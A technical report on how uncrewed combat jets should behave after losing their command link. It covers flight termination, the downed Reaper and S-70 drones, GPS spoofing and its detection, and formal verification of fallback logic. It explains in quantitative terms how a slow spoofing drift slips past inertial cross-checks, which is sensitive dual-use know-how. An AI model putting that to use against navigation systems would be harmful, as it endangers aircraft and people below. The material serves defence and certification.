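| Arriving from | Original flight plan | Lost-link procedure | Detour |
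|---|---|---|---|
| North-west | 4 / 3 | 4 / 3 (same route) | Not tested |
| South-west | 6 / 2 | 4 / 3 | Not tested |
| North-east | 6 / 3 | 4 / 3 | Not tested |
| South-east | 7 / 5 | 8 / 6 | 4 / 3 |

The procedure performed worst from the south-east, where the direct line crossed the very busy Dallas-Fort Worth International Airport. The detour halved the number of encounters. From the south-west, the procedure reduced encounters at the wider distance but slightly increased them at the narrower one. Total flight time had little effect on the number of encounters, and time near the airport was loosely related to it. The number also varied widely between flights on the same route, from zero to eight in the most extreme case. A fixed rule such as "fly directly to the start of the approach" is easy to predict and check, but planners still need to look at what lies along the line.

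The recorded aircraft could not react, so the counts measure how often a controller or pilot would have had to act, not how many collisions would have followed. The team chose a day with few storms, simulated only arrivals and assumed that the link never came back.

The numbers do not apply to combat jets. The Cessna cruised at 160 knots, about 300 km/h. A jet at 800 km/h would pass through busy airspace sooner but leave other aircraft less time to move out of its way. The simulation also had no jamming, no opponent and no aircraft hiding their positions. Its broader finding, that a detour can be safer than the direct route, probably holds for a combat jet crossing civil airspace on its way to or from a range.

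### Ending the flight

Flight termination means deliberately ending normal flight immediately to protect people elsewhere. It sacrifices the aircraft, so it makes sense only when flying on would be more dangerous than coming down. The jet needs empty ground or sea below and a mechanism that still works when much else has failed. The mechanism might cut the engine and set the control surfaces for a steep descent, or open a parachute on a lighter aircraft.

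A jet keeps moving forward as it falls, even if its flight is terminated immediately. Ignoring air resistance, an object that falls from a height of 10 km while moving horizontally at 250 metres a second lands about 45 seconds later and 11 km further on. A jet therefore has to end its flight well before it reaches the edge of its safe area.

NATO's clause on emergency recovery, U1412, requires every uncrewed aircraft system to have a last resort, which can be flight termination, an emergency recovery procedure or both. A recovery procedure is meant to minimise the risk to other people after a critical failure, for example by taking the aircraft to an unpopulated area for a forced landing. The crew can command it, or the aircraft can start it on its own. If the aircraft is to head for a site chosen in advance, the flight manual must state the site's dimensions.

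The last resort must work at every speed and height the aircraft can fly, in the worst combination of environmental conditions. If it needs electricity, it must draw on the most reliable supply and switch automatically to the battery when the main generating system fails. Another clause, U1413, requires the aircraft to stay controllable after an engine failure until it reaches a forced landing area. Emergency power must last for the whole glide, including the time the crew needs to notice the failure. With the link down, the crew may not notice at all, so the jet must detect the failure and choose a landing area itself.

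Designers must also protect termination, the last resort, from interference that could trigger it accidentally. This may be the hardest part of the clause to satisfy on a combat jet. If a lost link alone triggered termination, an opponent could destroy the jet with a jammer. If termination required a radio command, an opponent could jam the command or send a false one. A better trigger would probably combine conditions that the jet can check on board, such as being about to leave its approved area and having already failed to turn back.

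Under the same clause, blowing up the whole aircraft in flight is not an acceptable means of compliance. An explosion would scatter wreckage, and the aircraft would have to carry the explosive charge on every flight. Commanders might still want a charge to keep a jet's technology from an opponent, but that aim can conflict with protecting people on the ground.

Crewed aircraft have brought down drones from their own side in Afghanistan, and almost certainly in Ukraine. On 13 September 2009, US operators lost control of an MQ-9 Reaper during a combat mission over Afghanistan. The U.S. Air Force's *Reaper crashes in Afghanistan* states that the drone remained on a course that would have taken it out of Afghan airspace. A crewed aircraft then brought it down in a remote area, with no reports of civilian injuries. An Air Force spokesman quoted in Smithsonian magazine's *Robot airplane goes AWOL,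 gets shot down* said the order to engage came only after operators had exhausted all options to regain control.

According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-15E Helped Bring Down Errant MQ-9* (2010), which relayed a New York Times report on leaked Pentagon documents, a missile from an F-15E fighter knocked out the drone's engine as it approached Tajikistan. The operator regained control at the last minute and steered the drone into a mountainside.

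The Air Force did not initially know why it had lost control of the Reaper, as Harwood reported in *USAF Shoots Down Out-of-Control Reaper Over Northern Afghanistan*, and did not explain in its announcement why the drone kept its course instead of turning for home. The crash harmed nobody because the ground was empty and a fighter was close enough to catch the drone, but an airworthiness authority could not count on either condition for a fast jet.

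The second, less well documented case involves Russia's S-70 Okhotnik, a jet drone of more than 20 tonnes designed to work with the Su-57 fighter. On 5 October 2024, an S-70 came down near Kostiantynivka in eastern Ukraine, about 20 km from the front line according to BBC's *Mystery of Russia's secret weapon downed in Ukraine*. Footage shows two aircraft trails and a flash as a fast-moving object reaches one of them. The drone was identified from debris on the ground. According to Jennings, in *Ukraine conflict*, photographs also showed munitions in the wreckage, which indicates a combat mission. Debris damaged several houses but hurt nobody, a local official said in Espreso's *Ukrainian forces down Russian aircraft in Kostiantynivka, Donetsk region* (2024).

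A Russian fighter very likely fired the missile, though Moscow had not officially confirmed this in the early reports. Ukrainian forces first claimed to have shot down a Russian warplane. Jennings could not confirm from the video that the attacker was an Su-57. Britain's Ministry of Defence later concluded that Russia had shot down its own drone, according to Euromaidan Press' *UK intel*.

The Russians' loss of control over the drone is an inference. The British ministry considered it likely, and thought they had destroyed the S-70 to keep it out of Ukrainian hands. Analysts cited by the BBC suspected Ukrainian jamming. Unnamed Russian officials, whom Jennings cites from Russian news channels, said the drone malfunctioned during a test flight and was shot down for safety reasons. All these accounts fit the footage. Since the S-70's link-loss strategy is not public, the incident cannot show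 whether the drone had a suitable fallback or failed to follow one.

The incident is better evidence that a missile is a poor substitute for a planned termination. ABC News' *Ukraine downs a Russian warplane and Russia claims gains in the east* describes photographs of charred remains on a house that had caught fire. Ukrainian investigators quickly reached the wreckage, so if the Russians were trying to keep the technology from them, the attempt at least partly failed.

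### The strategy as a state machine

Engineers can write a link-loss strategy as a state machine, which lists the states the jet can be in and the triggers that move it from one to another. The jet is always in exactly one state, so an assessor can work through the list and check that every trigger leads to an acceptable state.

Civil planners already divide a lost link into timed phases. Sakakeeny and colleagues use a version that Cavan Solutions prepared for the FAA. At T0, the aircraft declares the loss and changes its transponder code to 7400 to alert controllers. It generally keeps to its current route until T1 to give controllers time to clear traffic from its path. It then starts the next part of its procedure, such as a hold or a diversion. The link returns at T2, but the event ends only at T3, when the aircraft resumes normal operations.

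The time between T0 and T1 must be long enough for a controller to notice that the link is lost. *Unmanned Aircraft System Loss of Link Procedure Evaluation Methodology* (Dean, Lubkowski and colleagues, 2012) describes a simulation built to estimate how often a controller would recognise a lost link before the aircraft's first manoeuvre.

A combat jet needs more states. Neither CCA's strategy is public, so the table below shows an illustrative one for the patrol jet. The turn-back point is the moment when the remaining fuel equals the fuel needed to get home plus the reserve.

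| State | What the jet does | Trigger and next state |
|---|---|---|
| Under command | Carries out its orders | Link unusable beyond the limit → steady flight |
| Steady flight | Keeps its course, signals the loss and tries to reconnect | Set time ends → holding, or continuing if the mission plan allows it |
| Holding | Circles in an approved block of airspace | Turn-back point → returning |
| Continuing | Works on its task inside an approved area | Time limit or turn-back point → returning |
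| Returning | Flies the stored route and lands | Landing fails or base is out of reach → diverting |
| Diverting | Flies to another stored airfield and lands | No airfield within reach → ending the flight |
| Ending the flight | Comes down on empty ground or sea | None |
| Handover | Keeps to its current fallback while the operator checks its condition | Operator accepts control → under command; link fails again → same fallback |

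Some triggers have to work in every state. If the jet reaches its turn-back point during steady flight, it should skip the hold and go home. If it is about to leave its approved area and cannot turn back, it should end the flight even if it has plenty of fuel. The jet can enter the handover state whenever the link returns, unless it has begun to end the flight or is too low to abandon a landing.

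An assessor could check most of this table against a map and a fuel chart, but not the path the mission autonomy would choose if the jet continued its mission. Even if the table is correct, the software may not carry it out correctly, as when the Fire Scout flew away from its base although its plan was to return there.

It can be dangerous for a jet to resume its last order when the link returns partway through a fallback, although this is the simplest design. The order may be out of date, and the jet may no longer have the fuel to carry it out. Suppose the link in the fuel example returns ten minutes after the jet declared it lost. The jet has held for 7.5 minutes and flown towards home for 2.5, so it is 267 km from base. It has 30 minutes of fuel, needs 20 to get home and must keep 10 in reserve. Flying back towards the patrol area for even one minute would use part of that reserve.

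The operator should see the jet's position, fuel and current fallback before giving it a new order. Until the operator accepts control, the jet should keep flying home. The software could reject any order that would use reserve fuel, or at least ask the operator to confirm it. If the link fails again during the handover, the jet should continue the same fallback without restarting any timers. Otherwise, an unreliable link could keep restarting a timed hold until the jet ran out of fuel.

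If the link returns when a landing jet is already below its decision point, the jet should still land. NATO defines that point as the height below which an aircraft may not be able to abandon its landing safely. Damage can also limit what an operator can do once the link is restored. By the time the Reaper's operator regained control, the drone had no engine, and the operator could choose little except where it would crash.

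## Jamming and false signals

A jet can return, hold or divert only if it knows where it is. An opponent close enough to attack the command link can often also attack satellite navigation systems, such as GPS, which supply position and time. An assessor must therefore consider four conditions, each with different evidence on board and a different safe response.

| Condition | What the jet can observe | What stays safe |
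|---|---|---|
| Jammed command link | Strong radio noise, few valid messages, normal navigation | Any approved fallback, including returning |
| Jammed satellite navigation | No satellite position, or one that comes and goes, while orders still arrive | Staying under command and navigating by inertial sensors for a limited time |
| Spoofed satellite navigation | A position that looks valid but may disagree with other sensors | Rejecting satellite positions and acting as if they were jammed |
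| Forged commands | Messages that fail an identity check | Ignoring them and keeping to the last genuine order or the current fallback |

The radio can help tell a jammed command link from a blocked one. The command frequency is quiet when a ridge blocks the signal, whereas under jamming the receiver picks up plenty of energy but few valid messages. The jet can use that difference to decide whether holding is worthwhile.

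Jammed satellite navigation is also fairly easy to notice because the receiver stops producing positions. The navigation system then switches to another mode, such as inertial or terrain navigation, as *Deep Sequence-to-Sequence Models for GNSS Spoofing Detection* (2025) describes.

A spoofed receiver keeps producing positions and marking them as valid, so the usual backup in crewed aircraft doesn't help. Flight management systems typically use GPS first and switch to inertial sensors and ground radio beacons when GPS is unavailable, according to *C/N0 Analysis-Based GPS Spoofing Detection with Variable Antenna Orientations* (2025). During spoofing, GPS still appears available, so nothing triggers the switch. False signals are common. In 2026, spoofing around the Persian Gulf and the Strait of Hormuz distorted the recorded positions of more than a thousand commercial ships. US border agency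 drones have also encountered spoofing near the Mexican border, according to *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (2026).

Cryptography lets the jet reject forged commands. The control station and the jet share a secret key, and the station uses it to compute a short code from each message. The jet repeats the calculation and discards any message whose code doesn't match. Each message also needs a counter, or an opponent could record a genuine order and send it again later. A message that fails the check must not reset the lost-link timer. Otherwise, forged messages could stop the jet from ever declaring its link lost.

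Jamming and spoofing are harder to defend against when combined. Jamming the command link makes the jet start its return, and false position signals then lead it off course. With the link jammed, the operator cannot see or correct the error. A stored route home is safe only if the jet can detect a false position by itself.

### Checking satellite positions against inertial sensors

An inertial navigation system measures the aircraft's acceleration and rotation. Starting from a known position, it adds up these measurements to work out speed and then distance. It needs no outside signal, so an opponent cannot jam it, but its small errors accumulate.

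Engineers usually combine it with satellite navigation in a Kalman filter, an algorithm that weighs each source by its expected error. The filter repeats four steps, often every second:

1. It predicts the jet's position from the last estimate and the inertial measurements.
2. It subtracts this prediction from the satellite position. Engineers call the gap the innovation.
3. It compares the gap with the error it expects from both sources together.
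4. If the gap is within a set limit, it moves its estimate part of the way towards the satellite position. If the gap is too large, it rejects the satellite position and keeps the prediction.

Suppose the expected gap is about 5 m and the limit is five times that, or 25 m. A false signal that suddenly shifts the position by 500 m fails the check. The filter rejects it, and the jet navigates by its inertial prediction, which engineers call coasting.

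Engineers at Honeywell built a more elaborate version, described in *Mitigating GPS Spoofing Threats with Honeywell GPS-Aided Inertial Systems* (2025). Receivers have long looked for a single faulty satellite by comparing its signal with the others, but a spoofer can falsify all the signals so that they agree. The Honeywell monitor instead compares the signals with the inertial system's prediction. It leaves out one satellite at a time, and if an unreasonable measurement remains each time, more than one signal must be wrong, which suggests spoofing.

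In Honeywell's simulations, the monitor reliably caught position jumps of 0.3 nautical miles (556 m) or more. Although Honeywell was testing its own product, and only in simulation, the result is believable because a jump is an easy attack to catch.

### Why a slow drift is harder to catch

The filter corrects its estimate with every satellite position it accepts, so a false position that moves slowly enough pulls the estimate along with it. The gap between the two then stays small even as the jet goes further off course.

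In this example, the limit is still 25 m, and each accepted position moves the estimate a tenth of the way towards that position. If the false position moves away from the true one at a constant speed, the gap between the false position and the estimate grows until each correction cancels that second's drift. The gap is then ten times the distance the false position drifts in a second. The figures in the table leave out ordinary noise and any other errors in the inertial sensors.

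| False signal | Gap in the check | Error in the jet's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 500 m jump | 500 m immediately | None, because the filter rejects it |
| Drift of 3 m/s | Passes 25 m after 18 s | About 29 m when the filter rejects it |
| Drift of 2 m/s | Levels off at 20 m | About 1,180 m after ten minutes |
| Drift of 0.5 m/s | Levels off at 5 m | About 295 m after ten minutes |

The filter catches a false drift of 3 m/s in seconds but never catches one of 2 m/s. Real filters also estimate speed and sensor errors, and those estimates can absorb a false drift too.

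In *Response Characteristics of Key Filtering Parameters and Applicability of Interference Detection*, Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2026) added simulated spoofing to data recorded on a road vehicle and measured the ratio of the gap to its normal noise under different attacks. A sudden 100 m jump produced position ratios of 260 to 510, even with poor inertial sensors. When the false position moved smoothly to a point 637 m away over a minute, the peak horizontal ratios with low-grade sensors were below ten. Better sensors made the smooth attack easier to detect, so an assessor has good reason to ask about sensor quality.

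One remedy is to add up small gaps over time, since random errors tend to cancel and a steady drift does not. *Carrier-phase and IMU based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Ground Vehicles* (2022) reports that an earlier method of this kind took 15 seconds to detect a drift of 5 m/s. By then the position would be off by 75 m, which is harmless at cruising height but more than the width of most runways. Kujur, Khanafseh and Pervan (2024) pair a monitor that accumulates gaps with a separate one for attacks that develop quickly.

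Another remedy is to delay using satellite positions. *Detection-Aware Delayed Multi-Sensor Fusion for UAV GNSS Spoofing Mitigation* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) simulated a small drone receiving false satellite positions that drifted at 0.5 m/s. When the drone's software used the positions immediately, it never detected the attack, because they had already corrupted the estimate it was checking them against. When it held each position for 10 to 15 seconds before using it, it detected more than 96% of attacks. Delays of 20 or 25 seconds were worse, because the drone's camera-based estimate drifted enough to raise false alarms in 10–20% of runs.

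Even the better setting raised a false alarm in about 3% of runs without an attack. The attacked runs lasted about two minutes. If the runs without an attack were equally long and the false-alarm rate stayed the same, a two-hour flight would have an 84% chance of at least one false alarm. A combat jet could not sensibly abandon its task at every alarm, but it could coast for a while.

A jet's better inertial sensors reduce the position error that builds up during quarantine. A system that drifts one nautical mile an hour drifts about 0.5 metres a second, so a 15-second wait adds about 8 m of error. Such a system also cannot distinguish a false drift of 0.5 m/s from its own error, which sets a rough lower limit on the false drift it can detect.

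A designer can get close to that floor by keeping a second inertial estimate that never uses satellite corrections. After ten minutes of the 2 m/s attack, the false position would be off by 1,200 m and the uncorrected estimate by only about 310 m, a difference that would be easy to detect.

Turbulence also makes spoofing easier to detect. An aircraft's inertial sensors register a gust's effect at once, but a spoofer has to see the aircraft move before copying the movement in the false signal. Tanıl, Khanafseh and colleagues (2016), in *Kalman Filter-based INS Monitor to Detect GNSS Spoofers*, analysed a Boeing 747 on final approach and concluded that a spoofer would need unrealistically accurate tracking, with no delay, to defeat their monitor. This is reassuring for a large aircraft in turbulence, but a jet cruising smoothly at altitude gives the monitor less movement to compare with the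 satellite signal.

### Flying without satellite positions

A jet that rejects a false satellite signal has to rely on its inertial system, whose error grows over time. In the earlier fuel example, a patrol jet held for 7.5 minutes and then flew home for 22.5 minutes. If it rejected satellite navigation when it declared its link lost, and its inertial system drifted steadily at one nautical mile (1,852 m) an hour, it would arrive 30 minutes later about 930 m from where its software calculated it to be.

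An error of 930 m is tolerable over open country if planners leave wide margins around hills, towns and the edges of the approved area. But a runway is typically 45 to 60 m wide, so the jet could not land on inertial navigation alone. It would also need a landing aid that doesn't depend on satellites, such as a radio landing beam. At 15 km from the runway, a 930 m sideways error is an angle of about 3.5 degrees, which is normally well inside the beam's coverage, so the jet could pick it up. An opponent might jam the beam too, but would have to get within range of the base.

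Other ways of fixing position can slow or remove the drift:

- **Terrain.** A radar altimeter measures the height of the ground along the jet's path, and software looks for the same profile on a stored map. This works well over hills and poorly over sea or flat desert. The altimeter must transmit, although mostly straight down.
- **Vision.** Cameras can track features on the ground to measure movement, or match the view to stored images to find an absolute position. In the simulations by Zhang and colleagues, tracking features with a camera and inertial sensors left errors of more than 10 m after 130 to 150 seconds. With genuine satellite positions added, errors generally stayed within about 2 m. The drone flew low and slowly over a campus, so the figures say little about a jet at 10 km, where cloud may hide the ground altogether.
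- **Stars.** A star tracker measures the angles of known stars. It needs no radio and works well above cloud. To turn those angles into a position, the jet must know exactly which way is down, and an error of one-sixtieth of a degree moves the answer by a nautical mile.
- **Other aircraft.** A jet that measures its distance to several aircraft in known positions can calculate its own. The aircraft have to transmit to do this, and a spoofer may have misled them all. The survey of drone traffic management lists spoofing detection by groups of drones as a subject for future research.

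The most practical way for a jet to return to a friendly base seems to be matching terrain along the route, then following a radio beam to the runway. Neither method needs an operator or a satellite, and an assessor can check the route's terrain in advance.

### The RQ-170 and the Texas trials

In December 2011, Iran displayed a nearly complete RQ-170 Sentinel, an American stealth drone that had disappeared on a CIA mission. How Iran got it remains disputed.

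In The Christian Science Monitor's *Iran hijacked US drone, says Iranian engineer*, an unnamed engineer said that Iranian specialists jammed a US drone's communications, forcing it onto autopilot. He said they then fed it false GPS positions, so that it landed in Iran while its navigation system placed it at its base in Afghanistan. According to him, the drone's underside was damaged because the altitudes of the two places differed by a few metres.

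American officials blamed a malfunction. Some told Good Morning America that the drone had failed over western Afghanistan and glided into Iran. SecurityWeek's *Air Force Says Iran Didn’t Down Captured Drone* reports that General Norton Schwartz, the Air Force's chief of staff, later said the service knew the cause but would not release it, and that Iran had played no part.

Some of the arguments against the Iranian account are weak. Dawn (2011) reported that the RQ-170 was programmed to fly back to base if it lost its link, and that officials took its failure to return as a sign of malfunction. But a drone deceived on its way home wouldn't return either. Current and former officials also thought jamming unlikely because the control system was highly encrypted, but encryption protects a message's content and doesn't stop noise from drowning it out. The drone's direct connection to a satellite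 is a better argument against jamming, since an antenna pointing upwards is harder to jam from the ground.

The size of the position error is a stronger objection. The drone came down 140 miles (225 km) inside Iran, so a navigation system that placed it in Afghanistan would have been wrong by at least that much. An inertial system drifting one nautical mile an hour would be less than 4 km out after two hours. A check comparing the satellite and inertial positions should have caught the difference, unless the drone had no working check or the false signal had also shifted its inertial estimate. The drone's navigation design is not public, so this objection makes the Iranian account less likely but does not rule it out. Some technical papers still repeat the claim as fact, including *Deep Sequence-to-Sequence Models for GNSS Spoofing Detection*.

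The incident drew a University of Texas team led by Todd Humphreys into drone navigation. Humphreys doubted the Iranian account because the RQ-170 probably had access to encrypted military GPS signals. In June 2012, at the Department of Homeland Security's invitation, his team tested whether false civil GPS signals could take over a drone at White Sands in New Mexico. The University of Texas at Austin's *Todd Humphreys’ Research Team Demonstrates First Successful GPS Spoofing of UAV* (2012) called it the first known unequivocal demonstration that this was feasible.

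The target was an $80,000 Hornet Mini, a small helicopter hovering at 50 feet (15 m), and the team transmitted from no more than a kilometre away. WNCG's *Todd Humphreys' Radionavigation Lab Demonstrates First Successful 'Spoofing' of UAVs* (2012) reports that the false signals made the autopilot descend until a safety pilot took over just before impact. Unmanned Systems Technology's *Adaptive Flight And University Of Texas Carry Out GPS Spoofing Tests* (2012) describes the result as the takeover of an "unprotected UAV in ideal conditions".

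The trial did not involve a fast aircraft, encrypted signals or a receiver with spoofing defences, so it gives little support to the Iranian account. The Hornet Mini combined GPS with an altimeter, a magnetometer and inertial sensors in a Kalman filter, but still followed the false signal. Carrying independent sensors is therefore not enough for a combat jet, and an assessor needs to see how the jet's software uses them to reject a bad position.

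In testimony to Congress that July, Humphreys recommended requiring spoof-resistant navigation on non-recreational civil drones above 18 pounds (8 kg) (Humphreys, 2012, *Taking It to the House*). He also warned that even the best defences were not foolproof.

### What a certifier can ask for

NATO's airworthiness code excludes deliberate interference with the command link, so a programme that relies on the code has to write its own criteria for these attacks. Three criteria would cover most of what is needed.

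**Authenticated commands.** The jet should act only on orders that pass an identity check, including orders from a backup control station. Testers can send it altered messages, recordings of earlier messages and messages made with the wrong key, then confirm that it rejects them all and that its lost-link timer keeps running. The programme also needs a way to replace keys after a jet comes down in hostile territory.

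The software should declare its navigation-integrity state at all times, stating whether it is treating satellite navigation as reliable and giving an upper bound on the aircraft's position error. The true error should almost never exceed this bound, so after 30 minutes of coasting the bound would be well above the 930 m in the example. The bound must also grow with time.

RTCA's DO-384, a standard for inertial systems with satellite corrections, offers a way to test such claims. It specifies jumps, constant false speeds and false accelerations, and the maker states which of these its system can detect and survive. Honeywell could claim 99% success over a five-minute attack only once the false speed reached about 50 metres a second, which would put the false position 15 km out by the end. In the worst acceleration case, its monitor succeeded in 93% of runs, below the 99% criterion.

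Those figures come from a compact civil unit, and a combat jet may carry better sensors. The standard's test attacks also occur in straight and level flight, after satellite outages of at most ten seconds. Honeywell's engineers consider these conditions not fully realistic. A certifier should add tests with hard turns and long outages.

The test should also cover the return to satellite navigation. After half an hour of coasting, the gap limit is so wide that a false position several hundred metres off could pass. The jet should therefore resume using satellite positions only after a second source, such as terrain, confirms them.

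The jet's fallback depends on the state of its navigation. With trusted navigation, it can follow its ordinary link-loss strategy. When it is coasting without trusted position fixes, it can still return if its error bound is smaller than the margins on its route and its destination has a landing aid that doesn't rely on satellites. It should not continue its task for long while coasting, because staying inside an approved area requires an accurate position relative to its edges.

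Once the bound on its position error exceeds the route's margins, the jet should head for the largest empty area it can reach and keep trying to fix its position from terrain or stars. If it can't get a fix, it should end the flight while everywhere it could come down, allowing for both the position error and the distance it would travel as it fell, is still empty ground or sea. A certifier can check this deadline before take-off from the drift rate and the map, without knowing which attack the jet will meet.

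## Testing and proving link-loss behaviour

Someone must show that the jet's software follows the approved route home, the fuel rule and the navigation deadline. The Fire Scout that flew towards Washington had a good plan, but its software did not follow it. To illustrate the work involved, the example below traces one requirement for the patrol jet from the first list of hazards to the flight manual. If the jet loses its link while above the minimum fuel state (the turn-back point from the earlier fuel example), it must hold, then return.

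### From a hazard to a target

Engineers start with a hazard analysis, which lists the ways the jet could hurt someone and gives each a severity and a tolerable probability. The jet might hold too long and run out of fuel on the way home, or drift out of its holding area into other traffic. It might also keep going without ever entering the hold, as the Reaper over Afghanistan did. Under NATO's definitions, an uncontrolled crash on a town would be catastrophic, while a controlled descent into empty desert would be no worse than hazardous.

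Aviation authorities often state safety targets as probabilities. Sogokon, Yuksek and colleagues (2023), in *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour*, cite American guidance that ties the acceptable risk from uncrewed aircraft to the death rate in general aviation per 100,000 flight hours. Suppose the authority for the patrol jet accepts one catastrophic failure of its link-loss behaviour per million flight hours (an invented figure). Dividing that rate by how often the jet loses its link gives the failure rate allowed for each response. If the jet loses its link once every 100 hours, the response may fail once in 10,000 link losses. If a jammer breaks the link every hour, the same aircraft's response may fail only once in a million.

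This treats every failure as catastrophic. If nine failures in ten happened over empty ground, the jet could fail ten times as often and still meet the target, but the programme would have to justify that ratio with a map of where the jet will fly.

### From a sentence to a formula

The requirement "On lost link above the minimum fuel state, hold, then return" is ambiguous. One programmer might have the jet check its fuel once, when it declares the link lost, while another might have it check continuously. The requirement also doesn't specify how soon the hold must start or what condition ends it.

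NASA built a tool called FRET to remove such gaps. *From Requirements to Autonomous Flight* (Dutle, Titolo and colleagues, 2020) describes how an engineer types a requirement in restricted English and the tool sorts it into six fields: scope, condition, component, the word "shall", timing and response. The first half of the patrol jet's requirement might become "In flight, when the link is lost and fuel is above the turn-back amount, the flight autonomy shall within 60 seconds satisfy holding."

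Even specialists make mistakes without this discipline. Dutle and colleagues first describe a setting that keeps a drone at least 250 feet horizontally *and* 50 feet vertically from other aircraft, but then write the requirement with *or*. A drone 300 feet from another aircraft at the same height violates the first version but satisfies the second.

FRET then translates the restricted English into temporal logic, a notation for statements about what must happen over time. Its symbol □ means "always" and ◇ means "eventually". Sogokon and colleagues describe a very common form, the response pattern □(P → ◇Q), which means that whenever P happens, Q follows at some later point. Let L stand for "the jet has declared a lost link", F for "fuel is above the turn-back amount" and H for "the jet is holding". With ∧ for "and" and a time limit in seconds, the requirement becomes:

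□((L ∧ F) → ◇[0,60] H)

The time limit matters because without it a jet that flew on for half an hour before holding would comply.

Designers would like to know that from every state the jet can reach, at least one course of action still leads to a runway or to empty ground. Linear temporal logic, the most familiar kind, cannot express that something is always possible. The related computation tree logic can, because it distinguishes what happens in every possible future from what happens in at least one.

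According to Sogokon and colleagues, most of industry still writes requirements in careful prose, partly because engineers find formal logic counter-intuitive. An assessor who can't read a logical formula can't tell whether it matches the written requirement, which is a good reason to keep the restricted English version next to the formula.

### Checking every state of a model

A model checker is a program that takes a simplified description of a system and tests whether a formula holds in every state the system can reach. If the formula fails, the checker produces a counterexample, a sequence of steps that leads to the failure.

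The formula above would fail quickly. Suppose the link-loss strategy allows 45 seconds of steady flight before the hold, and the jet declares a lost link with only 30 seconds of fuel to spare before its turn-back point. After 30 seconds it skips the hold and goes home, as it should. It never held, so the formula is false. The English sentence had the same gap, and a reader could easily have missed it. With ∨ for "or" and ¬ for "not", a corrected version is:

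□((L ∧ F) → ◇[0,60] (H ∨ ¬F ∨ ¬L))

Within 60 seconds, the jet must now be holding, have reached its turn-back point or have regained its link. Further formulas would be needed to specify that it keeps holding until it reaches the turn-back point or regains the link, and that it heads towards a runway within a few seconds of reaching the turn-back point.

A computer is needed because the conditions multiply. A fairly coarse description of the patrol jet might use these states:

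| Feature | States | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Flight phase | Taxi, take-off, transit, task, approach, landing | 6 |
| Command link | Working, uplink lost, downlink lost, both lost | 4 |
| Navigation | Trusted, coasting within the route's margins, error beyond the margins | 3 |
| Fuel | Above the turn-back amount, at or below it, into the reserve | 3 |
| Weapons | On board, none on board | 2 |

That makes 6 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 432 combinations. Each can change in 13 ways if a single feature changes, which gives 5,616 possible changes, although some cannot happen in practice. Timing adds far more cases, because a single outage that starts and ends on a whole second of a two-hour flight can happen in about 26 million ways. A model checker can handle this many cases, but there are far too many to flight-test.

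Sogokon and colleagues recount the best-known use of the method on an uncrewed aircraft, by Webster and colleagues in 2011. Webster's team checked a model of the aircraft's control system against Britain's Rules of the Air, which run to about 15,000 words. Formalising all of them was impractical, so the team chose three: turn right when another aircraft approaches head-on, make turns to the left near an aerodrome unless told otherwise, and don't taxi without permission.

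The last of these shows how an ordinary rule can complicate a fallback, though none of them is a lost-link rule. A jet that lands without a link cannot receive permission to taxi. If it follows the rule strictly, it stops on the runway, and the next jet returning without a link may have nowhere to land.

Sogokon and colleagues set two conditions for such a proof. The formula must have the same meaning as the rule, and the model must match the aircraft. The second condition is easy to violate. In the earlier fuel example, the jet turned back 300 km from base with 32.5 minutes of fuel, including a 10-minute reserve. If the model leaves out wind, a checker will correctly prove that the modelled jet gets home with its reserve intact. In a 100 km/h headwind, a real jet whose software also left out wind would take almost 26 minutes to get home and land with less than seven minutes of fuel.

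### Monitors for what the model leaves out

ICAROUS is NASA software that lets a drone fly beyond its operator's sight, avoid obstacles and keep clear of other aircraft. Dutle and colleagues considered it impractical to verify all of it formally, and noted that a proof about a model may not hold for the real software. They turned to runtime verification, in which a small program called a monitor checks during flight whether the aircraft is meeting a requirement.

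FRET translates the restricted English into temporal logic. A prototype tool called Ogma then translates the logic for Copilot, NASA's monitoring framework, which generates a monitor in C. The generated code uses a predictable amount of memory and time, so it should not slow the flight computer at a critical moment.

The project was still in progress in 2020, and the design has two weaknesses for a jet without a link. First, the monitor detects a violation but cannot correct it, unlike separate designs in which the monitor takes control. ICAROUS would alert the operator, who could bring the aircraft back to a safe state, but after a lost link the operator would not receive the alert. Second, the requirements could change between flights, and each change meant generating new monitors and reinstalling the system, which on a combat jet would mean new software on an approved aircraft. Dutle and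 colleagues suggest installing general monitors once and changing only their settings, a partial solution that would suit a certifier much better.

Monitors are probably more useful before the jet enters service. In *Stream Runtime Monitoring on UAS*, Adolf, Faymonville and colleagues (2018) report on about a year of work with the German Aerospace Center's research drones, which weigh up to 85 kg. They note that engineers can reuse one formal property in simulation, on a test rig and in flight, so the same definition of "held within 60 seconds" applies throughout. They found the properties extremely difficult and expensive to write, but thought the benefit to debugging and testing was immense. They also observe that failures in flight often come from events that break the designers' assumptions rather than from coding errors. It would therefore be worthwhile to monitor those assumptions too,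 such as the greatest headwind used in the fuel calculation.

More recent work addresses parts of the chain. *From High-Level Types to Low-Level Monitors* (2026) is about producing verified checkers for MAVLink, a message protocol common on small drones, and *Enforcing MAVLink Safety & Security Properties Via Refined Multiparty Session Types* (2025) applies another formal technique to the same protocol. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (2026) concerns trust in the monitors themselves. Bisimulation is a way of showing that two systems, such as a specification and the code generated from it, match step by step. *Airspace-aware Contingency Landing Planning* (2026) is about where an aircraft in trouble should land, given the airspace around it. A link-loss strategy for a combat jet would need all these parts, plus evidence that they work together.

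### Real hardware and deliberate link cuts

In hardware-in-the-loop simulation, engineers connect the jet's real flight computer to a simulator that supplies simulated sensor readings and calculates how the aircraft would move. The computer runs the same code as in flight, so these tests can reveal faults that an abstract model leaves out, such as a late message or two timers that expire together. Engineers can cut the link at any moment without risking an aircraft.

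Seapower reports that a US Navy team at Patuxent River connected Lockheed Martin's control station for the MQ-25, an uncrewed tanker for aircraft carriers, to Boeing's hardware-in-the-loop aircraft for the first time. The team then simulated a lost link to verify that the operator's display showed it properly. This is useful evidence for the crew alert that NATO requires, but not for what the tanker would do after losing the link.

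The fullest public account for a combat-type jet concerns the X-47B, a tailless experimental aircraft that Northrop Grumman built for the Navy. *Lessons Learned During Developmental Test of the X-47B Aircraft* (Loustaunau and Everson, 2012), written by the project officer and a company test pilot, describes how the team had to think of every "what if" on the ground and code a response. They planned all the lost-link routes in advance. They set the link timers long enough to outlast momentary interruptions and regain backup communications, but not so long that the jet would be slow to deal with another emergency.

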